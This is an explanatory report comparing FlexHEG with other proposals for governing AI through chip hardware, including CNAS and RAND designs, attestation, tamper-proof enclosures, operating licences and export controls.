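# FlexHEG compared with other proposals for governing AI through chip hardware

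## Why try to govern AI through its chips, and which proposals are compared here?

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, is a proposal to add a small, auditable processor and a tamper-proof casing to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. The owner of such a chip could then prove to a regulator, a business partner or a rival state what the chip had been doing. The processor could also block forbidden uses, if someone with the authority switched that function on. The idea belongs to compute governance, the attempt to oversee AI through the computing power ("compute") it needs.

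Two think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), published a hardware design in January 2024, and the research organisation RAND published its own ideas that month. In February, nineteen researchers made the general case for governing AI through compute. Some members of the US Congress want a law that requires exporters to check where their chips end up.

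### Chips, clusters and export controls

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of AI, usually a data-centre version of the graphics processing unit (GPU). One chip would take far too long to train a leading model, so developers connect thousands of chips into a cluster that works as a single machine. They measure the total arithmetic in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication.

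Clusters are hard to overlook because they are large and use a lot of power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an Amazon machine with 20,000 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage or cooling. A year later, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) referred to training runs on more than 100,000 chips.

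Governments now regulate these chips mainly through export controls. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* lists major updates in October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025. The United States has also loosened some controls. According to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the Commerce Department formalised a decision in January 2026 to permit exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China.

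Export controls apply at the moment of sale and have little effect afterwards. Exporters check a buyer against an official blacklist, but CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that a smuggler can set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. In one case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Officials also cannot see what a buyer does with a chip, so the rules have to cover harmless users as well as dangerous ones.

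Hardware could in principle help with both problems. In October 2023 the Commerce Department asked for proposals for chips that could limit the training of large models, and said it might exempt such chips from some controls. The CNAS and RAND papers came out in January 2024.

### What a chip can prove and what it can block

A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a function of a chip, or of hardware attached to it, that reports on or limits how someone uses the chip. An HEM doesn't always require new silicon. O'Gara and colleagues count network cards and switches as relevant hardware, and note that changing the firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, may sometimes be enough.

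Millions of people carry a HEM called the Secure Enclave, a security module in the iPhone. It lets the phone start only with legitimate firmware and a legitimate operating system, which helps deter theft and keeps unauthorised applications off the device. CNAS contrasts it with a worse precedent, the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which had a back door that let officials read private data. Because both are HEMs, a buyer can't tell from the label alone whose interests a mechanism serves.

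Most of the proposals rely on attestation, in which a device cryptographically signs a statement about its identity, software or activity. Typically, the manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures but not to forge them. When the device starts, a protected component computes a short fingerprint of the software. A remote verifier sends a fresh random number, and the device signs it together with the fingerprint. The verifier can then tell that the response came from a genuine device, that it isn't a replay of an earlier response, and which software is running.

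A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine should be unable to read or alter, and it can attest to the program running inside it. If that program counts the operations in a training run, a regulator could rely on the count without seeing the developer's data, as CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) explains.

With verification, the user proves a claim but the chip blocks nothing, whereas with enforcement the chip itself stops a forbidden use. One way to enforce a rule is an operating licence, a cryptographic permission that somebody must keep renewing for the chip to keep working normally. The difference matters particularly for smuggling, because a smuggler has no reason to volunteer evidence. But enforcement also gives whoever renews the licences power over other people's machines, which verification alone does not.

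Either way, the scheme fails if an attacker extracts the secret key, because the attacker can then sign any statement. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these technologies are generally not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Tamper-evident hardware keeps a permanent trace of an intrusion, which helps only if someone later inspects it. Tamper-responsive hardware reacts immediately, for example by erasing its keys, so that an opened chip cannot pass as intact. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) build FlexHEG around this kind of response and want it to withstand attacks even by states.

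### The argument of *Computing Power*

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are published, because they are information, but chips, which provide the compute, are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make chips the easiest of these inputs to govern.

The first property is detectability. Large clusters need big buildings and a great deal of electricity, and satellites can spot many of them. However, the paper concedes that an owner could hide a data centre underground, and that satellite images don't show what the machines are computing. Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing time, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm.

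The third property is quantifiability. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections, which is far easier than measuring a research team's talent. The last property is a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design when the paper appeared. A handful of firms could therefore put a new feature into nearly every leading chip. Hardware proposals depend most on this property, which could weaken if China builds its own supply chain.

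The case for governing AI through its chips depends largely on compute being important to AI. The paper's evidence for this comes largely from the history of AI training. The compute used to train notable systems doubled roughly every six months after 2010, and developers kept paying for it because larger runs kept producing more capable models.

Governments regulate the harmful uses of most products and could do the same for AI. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules to exist but think them insufficient against the gravest risks. A trained model needs much less hardware to run than it took to train, so copies are hard to trace after a leak or theft. Some harms can also spread far from where the model runs. For example, one user could design a pathogen and send the design anywhere. Training runs are fewer and larger, so they are a better target for oversight.

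The paper groups what governments could do with compute under three headings. Visibility means knowing who is developing which AI systems. For example, cloud companies could report very large customers, or an international registry could track each AI chip from factory to data centre. Allocation means changing who gets compute, which could be done through subsidies for public-interest research, export controls, a jointly owned international laboratory, or a government reserve that buys up chips and releases them slowly. Enforcement means preventing or responding to violations of a rule.

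The paper describes three hardware mechanisms, mostly under enforcement. The first would let chips exchange data at full speed only within an authorised group, so that nobody could assemble a huge cluster from them; RAND's "fixed set" is a version of this. The second would use a small co-processor to hold a signed certificate that a regulator renews, and the chip would slow down or stop once the certificate expired. The third would require several parties to sign a large training run before it could start, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. Under visibility, the paper adds a gentler option, in which chips keep secure logs that a developer can later show to inspectors.

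Sastry and colleagues call this sort of technical enforcement "highly speculative" and leave out many of the security and engineering details. They do not recommend any particular policy, and say they disagree about which of their examples would be desirable. *Computing Power* therefore argues for a class of policies and contains no chip design to compare with FlexHEG's part by part. Possible instruments within the paper's framework include FlexHEG, a registry, and a reporting rule for cloud companies.

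The paper describes a trade-off that FlexHEG tries to avoid. Rules in hardware are harder to remove and stay with the chip wherever it goes, while rules in software are easier to update but also easier for an attacker to change. *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the proposal, calls for both advantages, with no viable way around the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, and "maximum flexibility" for decision-makers without new hardware.

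### What could go wrong

Sastry and colleagues discuss at length the harm that compute governance could do. Monitoring might expose private activity or trade secrets, and a regulator's database of frontier training runs would be an obvious target for spies. They also worry that regulation could slow business. Digital industries, which account for about a tenth of US output, grew largely without anyone needing permission to compute. A threshold that covers only the largest companies today could cover ordinary firms later, as everyone's use of compute rises.

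The warning about concentrated power applies most directly to hardware enforcement. A regulator could use a remote off-switch, but so could a hacker who gains control of it or a government that wants to silence its critics. Large companies might capture the regulator and use it against competitors. Splitting control among several parties reduces the danger of one of them acting alone, but it also lets each of them block harmless work.

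The approach may not keep working, because better algorithms and cheaper chips steadily lower the cost of reaching any given level of ability, even as the cost of reaching the frontier rises. If the worst dangers come from whichever models are most capable at the time, regulators can keep finding those models through the compute they use. But if the danger begins at some fixed level of ability, more and more people will reach it on hardware nobody is watching. The paper argues that controls give society time, which it should use to build defences with the compute it can still govern.

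Some AI risks already involve too little compute for any plausible rule about large clusters to catch. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute used for models like GPT-4. Researchers also removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

In response, the paper proposes guardrails that would exempt consumer devices and small-scale computing, and limit compute controls to cases where the possible harm is too great to put right afterwards. It also proposes yearly reviews and legal protections such as judicial review. The exemption for small users looks realistic. By the paper's estimate, data-centre AI chips made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its main reporting threshold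 at 10^26 operations, and the paper estimates that renting that much compute would cost at least $100 million. This figure is too low, because the paper's own assumptions about chip speed and rental prices give about $520 million. $100 million is closer to the cost of a training run the size of GPT-4's.

Privacy technology is the guardrail most similar to FlexHEG. Sastry and colleagues imagine hardware that would show a regulator only whether a computation complied with the rules, perhaps in a single bit. Such a device would ease the worry about surveillance but leave open the question of who writes the rules.

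### The proposals and their authors

In order of first publication, the proposals are:

- *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, which CNAS (2024) released with IAPS on 8 January.
- *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND paper of January 2024 by Gabriel Kulp, Lennart Heim and colleagues.
- *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, of 14 February 2024, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and sixteen others.
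- FlexHEG, in the memo of July 2024 and then a three-part report of April 2025 by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David "davidad" Dalrymple. The original concept was Dalrymple's, and ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the report.
- The location-verification bills in Congress, chiefly the Chip Security Act of May 2025. It is one of three chip-security bills that may enter the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, discusses the version that a House committee passed in March 2026.

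Several people worked on more than one of these documents. Aarne worked on both the CNAS and IAPS report and FlexHEG, and Heim on both the RAND paper and *Computing Power*. Kulp, from the RAND team, and Petrie, from the FlexHEG team, later wrote the 2025 workshop report on hardware mechanisms with O'Gara and others. Agreement between these documents about what chips could do therefore partly reflects the judgement of a small circle of colleagues, and should count for less than agreement between independent teams.

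## How would FlexHEG work?

The three-part FlexHEG report includes an overview by Petrie and colleagues. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers agreements between states. Rival governments might accept limits on AI if a neutral inspector could check compliance without passing on secrets, but it is very hard to find an inspector whom every major power would trust. All three parts start from this problem and propose using a device as the inspector.

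### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

In the basic design, a sealed casing holds an AI chip and a guarantee processor, which is a small general-purpose computer. The guarantee processor observes what the AI chip does, checks this against a claim or a rule, and signs the result. One guarantee processor could also monitor several AI chips in a larger casing.

The guarantee processor would be separate from the GPU mainly to make it easier to trust. Chip companies keep their GPU designs secret, but they could publish the design of a small, simple processor without revealing much. Auditors from several countries could then compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. If governments still distrusted any single supplier, the device could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority.

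The processor must also be fast enough to check some of the AI chip's work. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so that it could recompute the work of one of that chip's 192 processing blocks.

The enclosure's required strength depends on what the chips' owner is promising. A tamper-evident casing is enough if the owner only wants to prove what the chips did in the past and allows inspections. For promises about future use, the casing has to disable the chip before anyone can free it from the guarantee processor's control, because a government that has openly left a treaty would not be deterred by leaving evidence of tampering.

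A fine conductive mesh embedded in the casing could detect a break-in, since drilling through it would change its electrical resistance, which the device would measure continuously. Other sensors could watch for lasers, radiation and sudden changes in voltage or temperature, with a battery to keep them running if someone cuts the power. If the device detected tampering, it could erase its keys and also destroy the AI chip by discharging capacitors into it or triggering thousands of microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

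AI chips are hard to seal in an enclosure because they need cooling and sometimes repair. A single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected stops to hardware. Some hardware faults require a technician to open the enclosure. A larger enclosure could hold spare chips, but a single successful break-in would then expose more chips.

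### The interlock

If the guarantee processor only monitors the AI chip from outside its data path, an attacker may be able to feed it false readings. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour a layout they call an interlock, in which all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through the guarantee processor, which can inspect, encrypt or block them. The AI chip can remain a black box, so its designer has to disclose less and the system is easier to adapt to a new chip.

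The interlock also controls which chips can work together. Before a job starts, the operator declares which devices will exchange data. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its approved partners and generates a new key for its outgoing data. It sends that key, encrypted, only to those partners, so any other chip that receives the data cannot read it.

Encryption takes computing power, and Petrie and Aarne estimate how much for Nvidia's H100. They assume about 50 operations to encrypt each byte and another 25 to authenticate it, or 75 in total. NVLink, the fast connection between neighbouring GPUs, carries 900 GB per second:

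(900 × 10^9 bytes/s × 75 operations/byte) ÷ (1.98 × 10^15 operations/s) ≈ 3%

The denominator is the number of simple integer operations an H100 can perform per second. The same sum gives 11% for all traffic between the chip and its memory, at 3,000 GB per second, and 0.5% for PCIe, the slower connection that leads to the wider network. (The paper's PCIe line prints 3,000 GB per second again, but its result fits the 128 GB per second that the paper gives elsewhere.)

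These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits could do the work more efficiently. The authors guess that developers would normally tolerate a cost increase of only 1–2%, or 5% if regulation required it. An interlock at the edge of the network would easily stay within those limits, but one between the chip and its memory probably wouldn't.

The most promising place for outsiders to build an interlock is the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Modern cards already have encryption hardware and programmable processors, and Amazon uses its own cards as a security boundary. But NVLink traffic within a rack never passes through the card. The card would have to read the GPU's memory to get information about that traffic, and a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake what it reads.

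### Proving how much compute a model used

Suppose a developer trained a model on devices A, B and C and wants to prove that the training took less than L FLOP, without revealing the exact figure.

1. The operator switches each device off and on again to clear leftover data, and each guarantee processor sets its counter to zero.
2. While the AI chips work, the guarantee processors count their operations, for example from the chips' built-in performance counters.
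3. Signed receipts travel with the data that the devices exchange. For the finished model, they show that A contributed X FLOP, B contributed Y and C contributed Z.
4. A guarantee processor checks the signatures and adds up the receipts to get X + Y + Z.
5. If the total is below L, the processor signs a new receipt that states only this fact. The developer gives it to the verifier, who checks the signature.

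If X, Y and Z were 3 × 10^24, 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24, the total would be 9 × 10^24, and the developer could prove that it was below 10^25. The verifier would not learn the total or how the devices had divided the work.

A real cluster needs a more careful way to count operations because its chips send data back and forth. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip added this total to its own 2,000, it would count its own work twice and report 5,000. Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate count for every chip that influenced its data, and updates a count only when it receives a higher one. With a million chips, these counts would take up about 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips routinely exchange.

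A developer could also cheat by doing part of the training elsewhere and bringing in the result disguised as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect outside data and sign its digital fingerprint, or that the device could accept such data only after a long delay. If each run had to stop at 10^26 FLOP and its results could re-enter only after three months, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10^27. The nine gaps between them would add up to 27 months. (The authors count ten gaps and say 30.)

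A FLOP count is one of the easier claims to check. Checking whether a developer used reinforcement learning, for instance, is harder, because the guarantee processor needs a record of the operations and of how data moved between them. The authors would prefer to have the developer's software declare each operation as it happens, while the guarantee processor recomputes a random sample. They say this needs significant research. The records would also be large. At 10 KB per second from each chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce 1 GB every second.

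Proving that something did not happen is even harder. To show that it carried out no secret training run, a developer must account for all the computing time in its data centres, including time when chips were idle. Even then, the proof covers only the data centres the verifier knows about.

### Who sets the rules

The owner could set up the same hardware to be more or less binding. In a verification-only setup, the owner decides whether to share each receipt. A state that refused would face suspicion or retaliation from other states.

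An owner can also make a binding commitment by placing its own chips under a rule that it cannot cancel for a fixed period, and it can prove to others that it has done so. Two rivals could exchange such commitments and renew them well before they expired, so that each would have some warning if the other planned to withdraw.

The strictest option is an enforced ruleset, which applies to the chips no matter who owns them. For example, the chips might halt any training run that exceeds a FLOP limit. A ruleset could also require an operating licence for some or all uses.

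The parties who sign firmware updates control the rules. The guarantee processor accepts new firmware only if at least *k* of *n* authorised parties have signed it. The signer could be the chip's owner alone or a group of states. In the basic scheme that Aarne and Petrie propose for a treaty, a small set of major states or blocs must all sign, so any of them can veto a change. This protects each member from the others, but the rules can be only as strict as the member least concerned about risk will accept. A supermajority could act faster, but it could also slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival.

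In a verification-only setup, nobody has to force an update, because each receipt shows which version produced it. But under an enforced ruleset, owners could avoid a new rule by not installing the update, so each version would expire after perhaps three months, as measured by a clock inside the device. A chip without a current version would then lock down or fall back to a restrictive baseline, which might allow only small clusters or workloads that the signers had already approved.

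Expiry creates a new danger, since one state could disable everyone's chips by refusing to sign anything. A state that had secretly found a way round the controls on its own chips would be especially tempted to do this. Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of signers, such as a majority, extend the current version. But if extensions are too easy to get, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and keep using the old version in a hidden data centre. The paper offers only partial remedies.

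Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on enforced rules, even though it is easier to leave. If one side cheats on a verification agreement, the other can respond at once, whereas enforced rules would keep the honest side's chips locked while the cheater pulled ahead.

### Four routes to deployment

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to get these functions into data centres:

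| Route | What changes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | The chip or its circuit board includes a guarantee processor | Best security and access to data | Slow, and needs the chip designer's help |
| Retrofit | Technicians add or swap a part, such as the network card | Works with existing chips | Easier to separate from the AI chip |
| Firmware | Processors already in the server run new low-level code | Needs no new parts | Needs the manufacturer's signature, and physical attacks can defeat it |
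| Software | A program runs in a trusted execution environment | Fastest, and outsiders can write it | Can verify but not enforce |

Integrated hardware would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace ordinary chips in frontier AI development. This includes 1 to 4 years to change all the leading chip designs, which is a rough guess, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier, based on Epoch AI's data about Nvidia's sales. The estimate for older chips assumes that the stock of chips keeps growing quickly. If growth slows, they will matter for longer.

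This timeline begins only when a manufacturer starts work. Had Nvidia started in April 2025, it would have completed the integrated replacement between early 2029 and early 2033, too late for the goal of having FlexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. The goal was set for 2027 because developers may still be using the data centres of the late 2020s when far more powerful AI arrives.

They therefore recommend a retrofit, with a tamper-evident enclosure and a modified network card. They estimate that it would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate projects total roughly 40 to 90 person-years or more, excluding the work of combining the parts. The system could be deployed within two to four years if it proved easy to fit into modern data centres. The earliest date, spring 2027, would require a full-sized programme from the start.

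Software is further along. In 2025, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were already using trusted execution environments to produce signed records of how a developer had trained a model. Petrie and Aarne think this approach may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it, but probably not secure against a state with unrestricted access to the machines.

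### The retreat from the original vision

Dalrymple had imagined a chip that would check every rule itself and send nothing back, so no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Dalrymple's February 2025 talk, *flexHEG*, lists requirements for the device, including a guarantee that no future update could make it spy covertly on its owner. The device should work even if data can flow in but not out. New policies might arrive every ten minutes to allow a response to an emergency, and the signers should be able to permanently rule out certain kinds of future policy.

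Two months later Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judged key parts of this vision probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot check every rule that matters, partly because nobody can yet define a "safe" model precisely enough, so someone has to share information with an authority. Governments would also need to trust that the device was almost flawless, which they could hardly do before it was widely used. In practice they would want inspections, and inspectors would need a register of the chips' owners and locations.

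To guarantee that no future update could add surveillance, engineers would have to define "backdoor" or "phoning home" in a formal language and write the ban into firmware that nobody could ever correct. Even if they managed this, the governments in charge might not choose to restrict themselves, and some states might see binding international rules as a violation of their sovereignty.

The 2025 design must still be open and updateable, and its basic functions must work without reporting to anyone. But it also covers chips whose owners send out evidence, voluntarily or because a government demands it. The authors now think the best way to preserve the spirit of the original is to use FlexHEG for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and to drop forced updates. This is a large concession because Dalrymple had described blocking computations as the core function for governance.

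### Limits the authors admit

A chip cannot detect its user's intent. For example, searching a computer system for weaknesses involves the same calculation whether the user plans to repair them or exploit them.

Developers could also split a large system into several smaller networks, train each one below the limit, and send every question to the network best suited to answer it. Each chip would detect only a modest model. Petrie and colleagues expect the split to make the system less capable, so lower limits could compensate, but they offer this as an intuition and cite no experiment. They also suggest regulators could look for clusters of similar training runs.

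The overview calls for enclosures that withstand attacks by states. Petrie and Aarne's most serious admission is that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. When they wrote, only four devices on sale had the top rating under the main US standard for such hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model.

The number of devices an attacker must open depends on the attacker's aim. One may be enough to steal a model, whereas a state that wants to evade a training limit may have to open thousands. An enclosure that is expensive to defeat each time could therefore still protect a treaty on training, provided the attacker doesn't find a software flaw that unlocks every device at once.

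### Progress by late 2026

Funding for FlexHEG has been small so far. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced a $4.1 million round (*SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)*), less than half the low end of Petrie and Aarne's range. The largest recommended grants were about $1.3 million for two projects at Earendil and $1.2 million for Amodo Design. TamperSec was to receive $461,000, and most of the rest was for universities.

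A later funding call, Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, announced plans to award $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms of all kinds. It also raised the possibility of a similar sum to start an organisation that would build working FlexHEGs in two to three years. Longview Philanthropy expected less security than FlexHEG aims for. It thought a state willing to break the rules openly could probably not be stopped from tampering.

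A hardware prototype that measures a chip's power use existed by April 2025. Power readings can help identify a workload but cannot block one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) cites new work by Happel on tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips. A survey from the same month, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), reports no prototype of the cryptographic licensing that forced updates would rely on.

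Nvidia has developed one feature that a FlexHEG would need, though for commercial reasons. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 system, announced in January 2026, encrypts all NVLink traffic among 72 GPUs, according to VentureBeat. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported only that Nvidia had hinted at such a feature. The encryption protects data in transit, but a FlexHEG would also need an auditable guarantee processor and an enclosure.

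*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that an early FlexHEG report estimated convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work. More than two years after the first memo, no one appears to have made a complete device public. Large-scale deployment in 2027 now looks very unlikely, although developers could use software verification or a modified network card sooner.

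Some researchers are trying to avoid the hardest part, making a chip that rival states would all trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster with existing commercial equipment. By its estimate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million tokens (fragments of text) per second would send out only about 40 GB per second, which such equipment could handle. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on network taps. Such records could later help check a developer's declarations, but they would not reveal an undeclared cluster.

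## How does FlexHEG differ from the CNAS and RAND designs?

FlexHEG is meant to help rival states check each other's promises. The CNAS and RAND designs are meant to help one state, the United States, which has little control over chips once they leave the country. With either design, the government would keep some control over exported chips, so it could allow more exports.

### The CNAS security module

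CNAS and IAPS propose a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module checks that the chip's firmware and software are genuine and up to date. Where the rules require an operating licence, it also checks that the manufacturer or a regulator has issued a current one for that chip. If a check fails, the module blocks the chip, so owners cannot ignore a security patch and keep using the chip.

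The module controls only whether the chip runs. A regulator would rely on attestation from a trusted execution environment to find out what the chip is doing. A user who refused a legally required check could lose the licence.

CNAS thinks most of the parts its design needs already exist. Google remotely checks that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised, and many multiplayer games use a hardware module to prevent cheating. The main gap is physical security, and how much a chip needs depends on who has it. CNAS considers minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, where an "adversary" is anyone trying to get round the mechanism, including an ordinary company dodging a regulation. Tamper-evident hardware and occasional inspections may be enough against a covert adversary, but not against an open one.

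The rollout would follow the same order. Firmware with a simple licence could go first to chips that the United States already plans to export to places with a high risk of smuggling. Tamper-evident chips would come next, and later generations would move towards full tamper-proofing. CNAS wants extensive testing before anyone relies on these chips in China, starting with a public prize for finding security flaws in current chips.

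Under the CNAS proposal, chip companies would do most of the work in return for market access. For example, the Commerce Department could promise not to extend export controls to new countries if companies built certain features into their chips. In a follow-up that December, CNAS (2024) suggested that the department define a set of features that would protect exported chips from new restrictions.

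### RAND's licence and fixed set

RAND's paper appeared ten days after the CNAS report. Its subtitle, as given in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, begins "Developing Technical Solutions to Exempt Items" and then names two export-control categories. The paper discusses two mechanisms that could qualify a chip for such an exemption.

Offline licensing is close to the CNAS operating licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes RAND's version, in which a chip falls to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expires. Intel already sells a similar product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay.

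Both papers were broad overviews that gave no detailed design for the licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) provided one. In that design, the licence is a small signed file containing a chip's identity, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work.

1. The chip checks that the file names this chip, that the regulator's signature is genuine, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
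2. It permanently records the serial number, so that the owner cannot use the file twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
3. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts until it receives another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles per second. The owner can transfer the licence file to the chip by any means, so the chip needs no internet connection. Regular renewal is essential because an owner could block a "stop" signal but cannot forge a licence.

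Petrie thought firmware could add this licensing scheme to existing chips, such as Nvidia's H100, within a year. The design has several weaknesses. The chip's secure memory may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for recording used licences, and owners could stockpile licences before a regulator cut them off. Someone with physical access might also get unauthorised firmware past the start-up check by disturbing the voltage at the right moment, though Petrie expected such attacks to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

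A fixed set lets chips exchange data at full speed only within a pre-authorised group. The Commerce Department had asked for comments on a limit of 1 GB per second outside the group, whereas an H100 can exchange 900 GB per second with neighbouring chips. The limit would make training one model across many groups too slow to be worthwhile.

That assumption is getting weaker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one such project, INTELLECT-1, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Nobody has shown this works for the largest models, but a fixed set gives less protection as these methods improve.

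### Both mechanisms are possible settings of FlexHEG

Petrie and colleagues take the term "operating licence" from the CNAS report and note that RAND described a similar mechanism. A FlexHEG could require a licence for all use or only for certain actions, such as very large training runs. It could also create a fixed set. Petrie and Aarne point out that the guarantee processor controls which other chips can decrypt its data, so it can confine a job to a limited number of chips.

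FlexHEG's restrictive baseline, the fallback for a chip whose licence has lapsed, also allows small clusters. Petrie and colleagues compare this baseline to a bill of rights, and see little point in restricting small clusters because determined criminals could get that much compute elsewhere. If the authorities also approved the most popular models in advance, most chips that only run finished models might never need a licence. But if the baseline turned out to have a loophole, nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction.

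### How the designs compare

| | CNAS and IAPS | RAND | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hardware observes | Firmware version and licence; the workload only through attestation | How long the chip has run, or which chips it exchanges data with | Data entering and leaving the chip, and the operations behind a result |
| Who must trust whom | Buyers must trust the manufacturer and the regulator | Buyers must trust whoever issues licences or approves groups | Rivals must trust a device that all of them can inspect |
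| Who can change the rules | The manufacturer or a regulator | The licence issuer or the authority that approves groups | *k* of *n* signers, from the owner alone to a group of states |
| Attacker assumed | Ranges from a company evading a rule to an open adversary | A buyer or smuggler who has the chip | Ultimately a state, acting secretly or openly |
| Development time | 18 months to 4 years | Under 1 year for Petrie's firmware licence | 1 to 4 years if built into new chips |

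The CNAS estimate covers only the development of secure chips, so the comparable figure from Petrie and Aarne is the 1 to 4 years in which they think designers could change all the leading chips. Their total of 3.7 to 7.9 years also includes the wait for older chips to become obsolete. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the CNAS report adds another four years for wide deployment, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years.

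These figures don't show that the two designs are equally hard to build. The FlexHEG estimate is a rough guess at how long any change to a leading chip takes. Petrie and colleagues say separately that very strong physical security and sophisticated verification could take several years.

The difference in trust matters more. Aarne and Petrie see FlexHEG's most distinctive advantages in international governance, where China, for example, would have to believe a statement from an American chip, and the United States would have to believe one from a Chinese data centre. An open design and several signers are worth the extra work there. But if the United States only wants smuggled chips to stop working, the smuggler doesn't need to trust the device, and a licence is enough and takes far less engineering.

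### A limit of 10^25 FLOP per training run

Suppose a government wants to cap each training run at 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. For simplicity, assume each chip always runs at its full speed of 10^15 operations per second.

With a fixed set of 1,000 chips, the run reaches the limit after:

10^25 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

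A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 28 hours, so the fixed set slows the developer down a hundredfold. However, nothing stops the run when it reaches the limit on day 116. If the developer keeps going for a year, the run reaches about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. To keep a year-long run under the limit, the government would have to allow no more than 317 chips in a set, which would also restrict users who don't want to train a large model.

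A licence can cap the total computation a chip performs. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, one of Petrie's example licences covers about 6.7 × 10^20 FLOP, so 15,000 of them add up to about 10^25 FLOP. But the chip counts only its own clock cycles, so the regulator cannot tell whether the owner used the 15,000 licences for one large training run, many small experiments or answering customers' questions. To be certain that no training run exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the regulator would have to keep each owner's total use, for all purposes, below that limit and make sure that owners did not pool their chips.

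FlexHEG's receipts track data from chip to chip, so they can be used to measure the size of each run. A developer with 100,000 chips could carry out many runs at once and prove that each was below the limit. Alternatively, the chips could halt any run that reached the limit.

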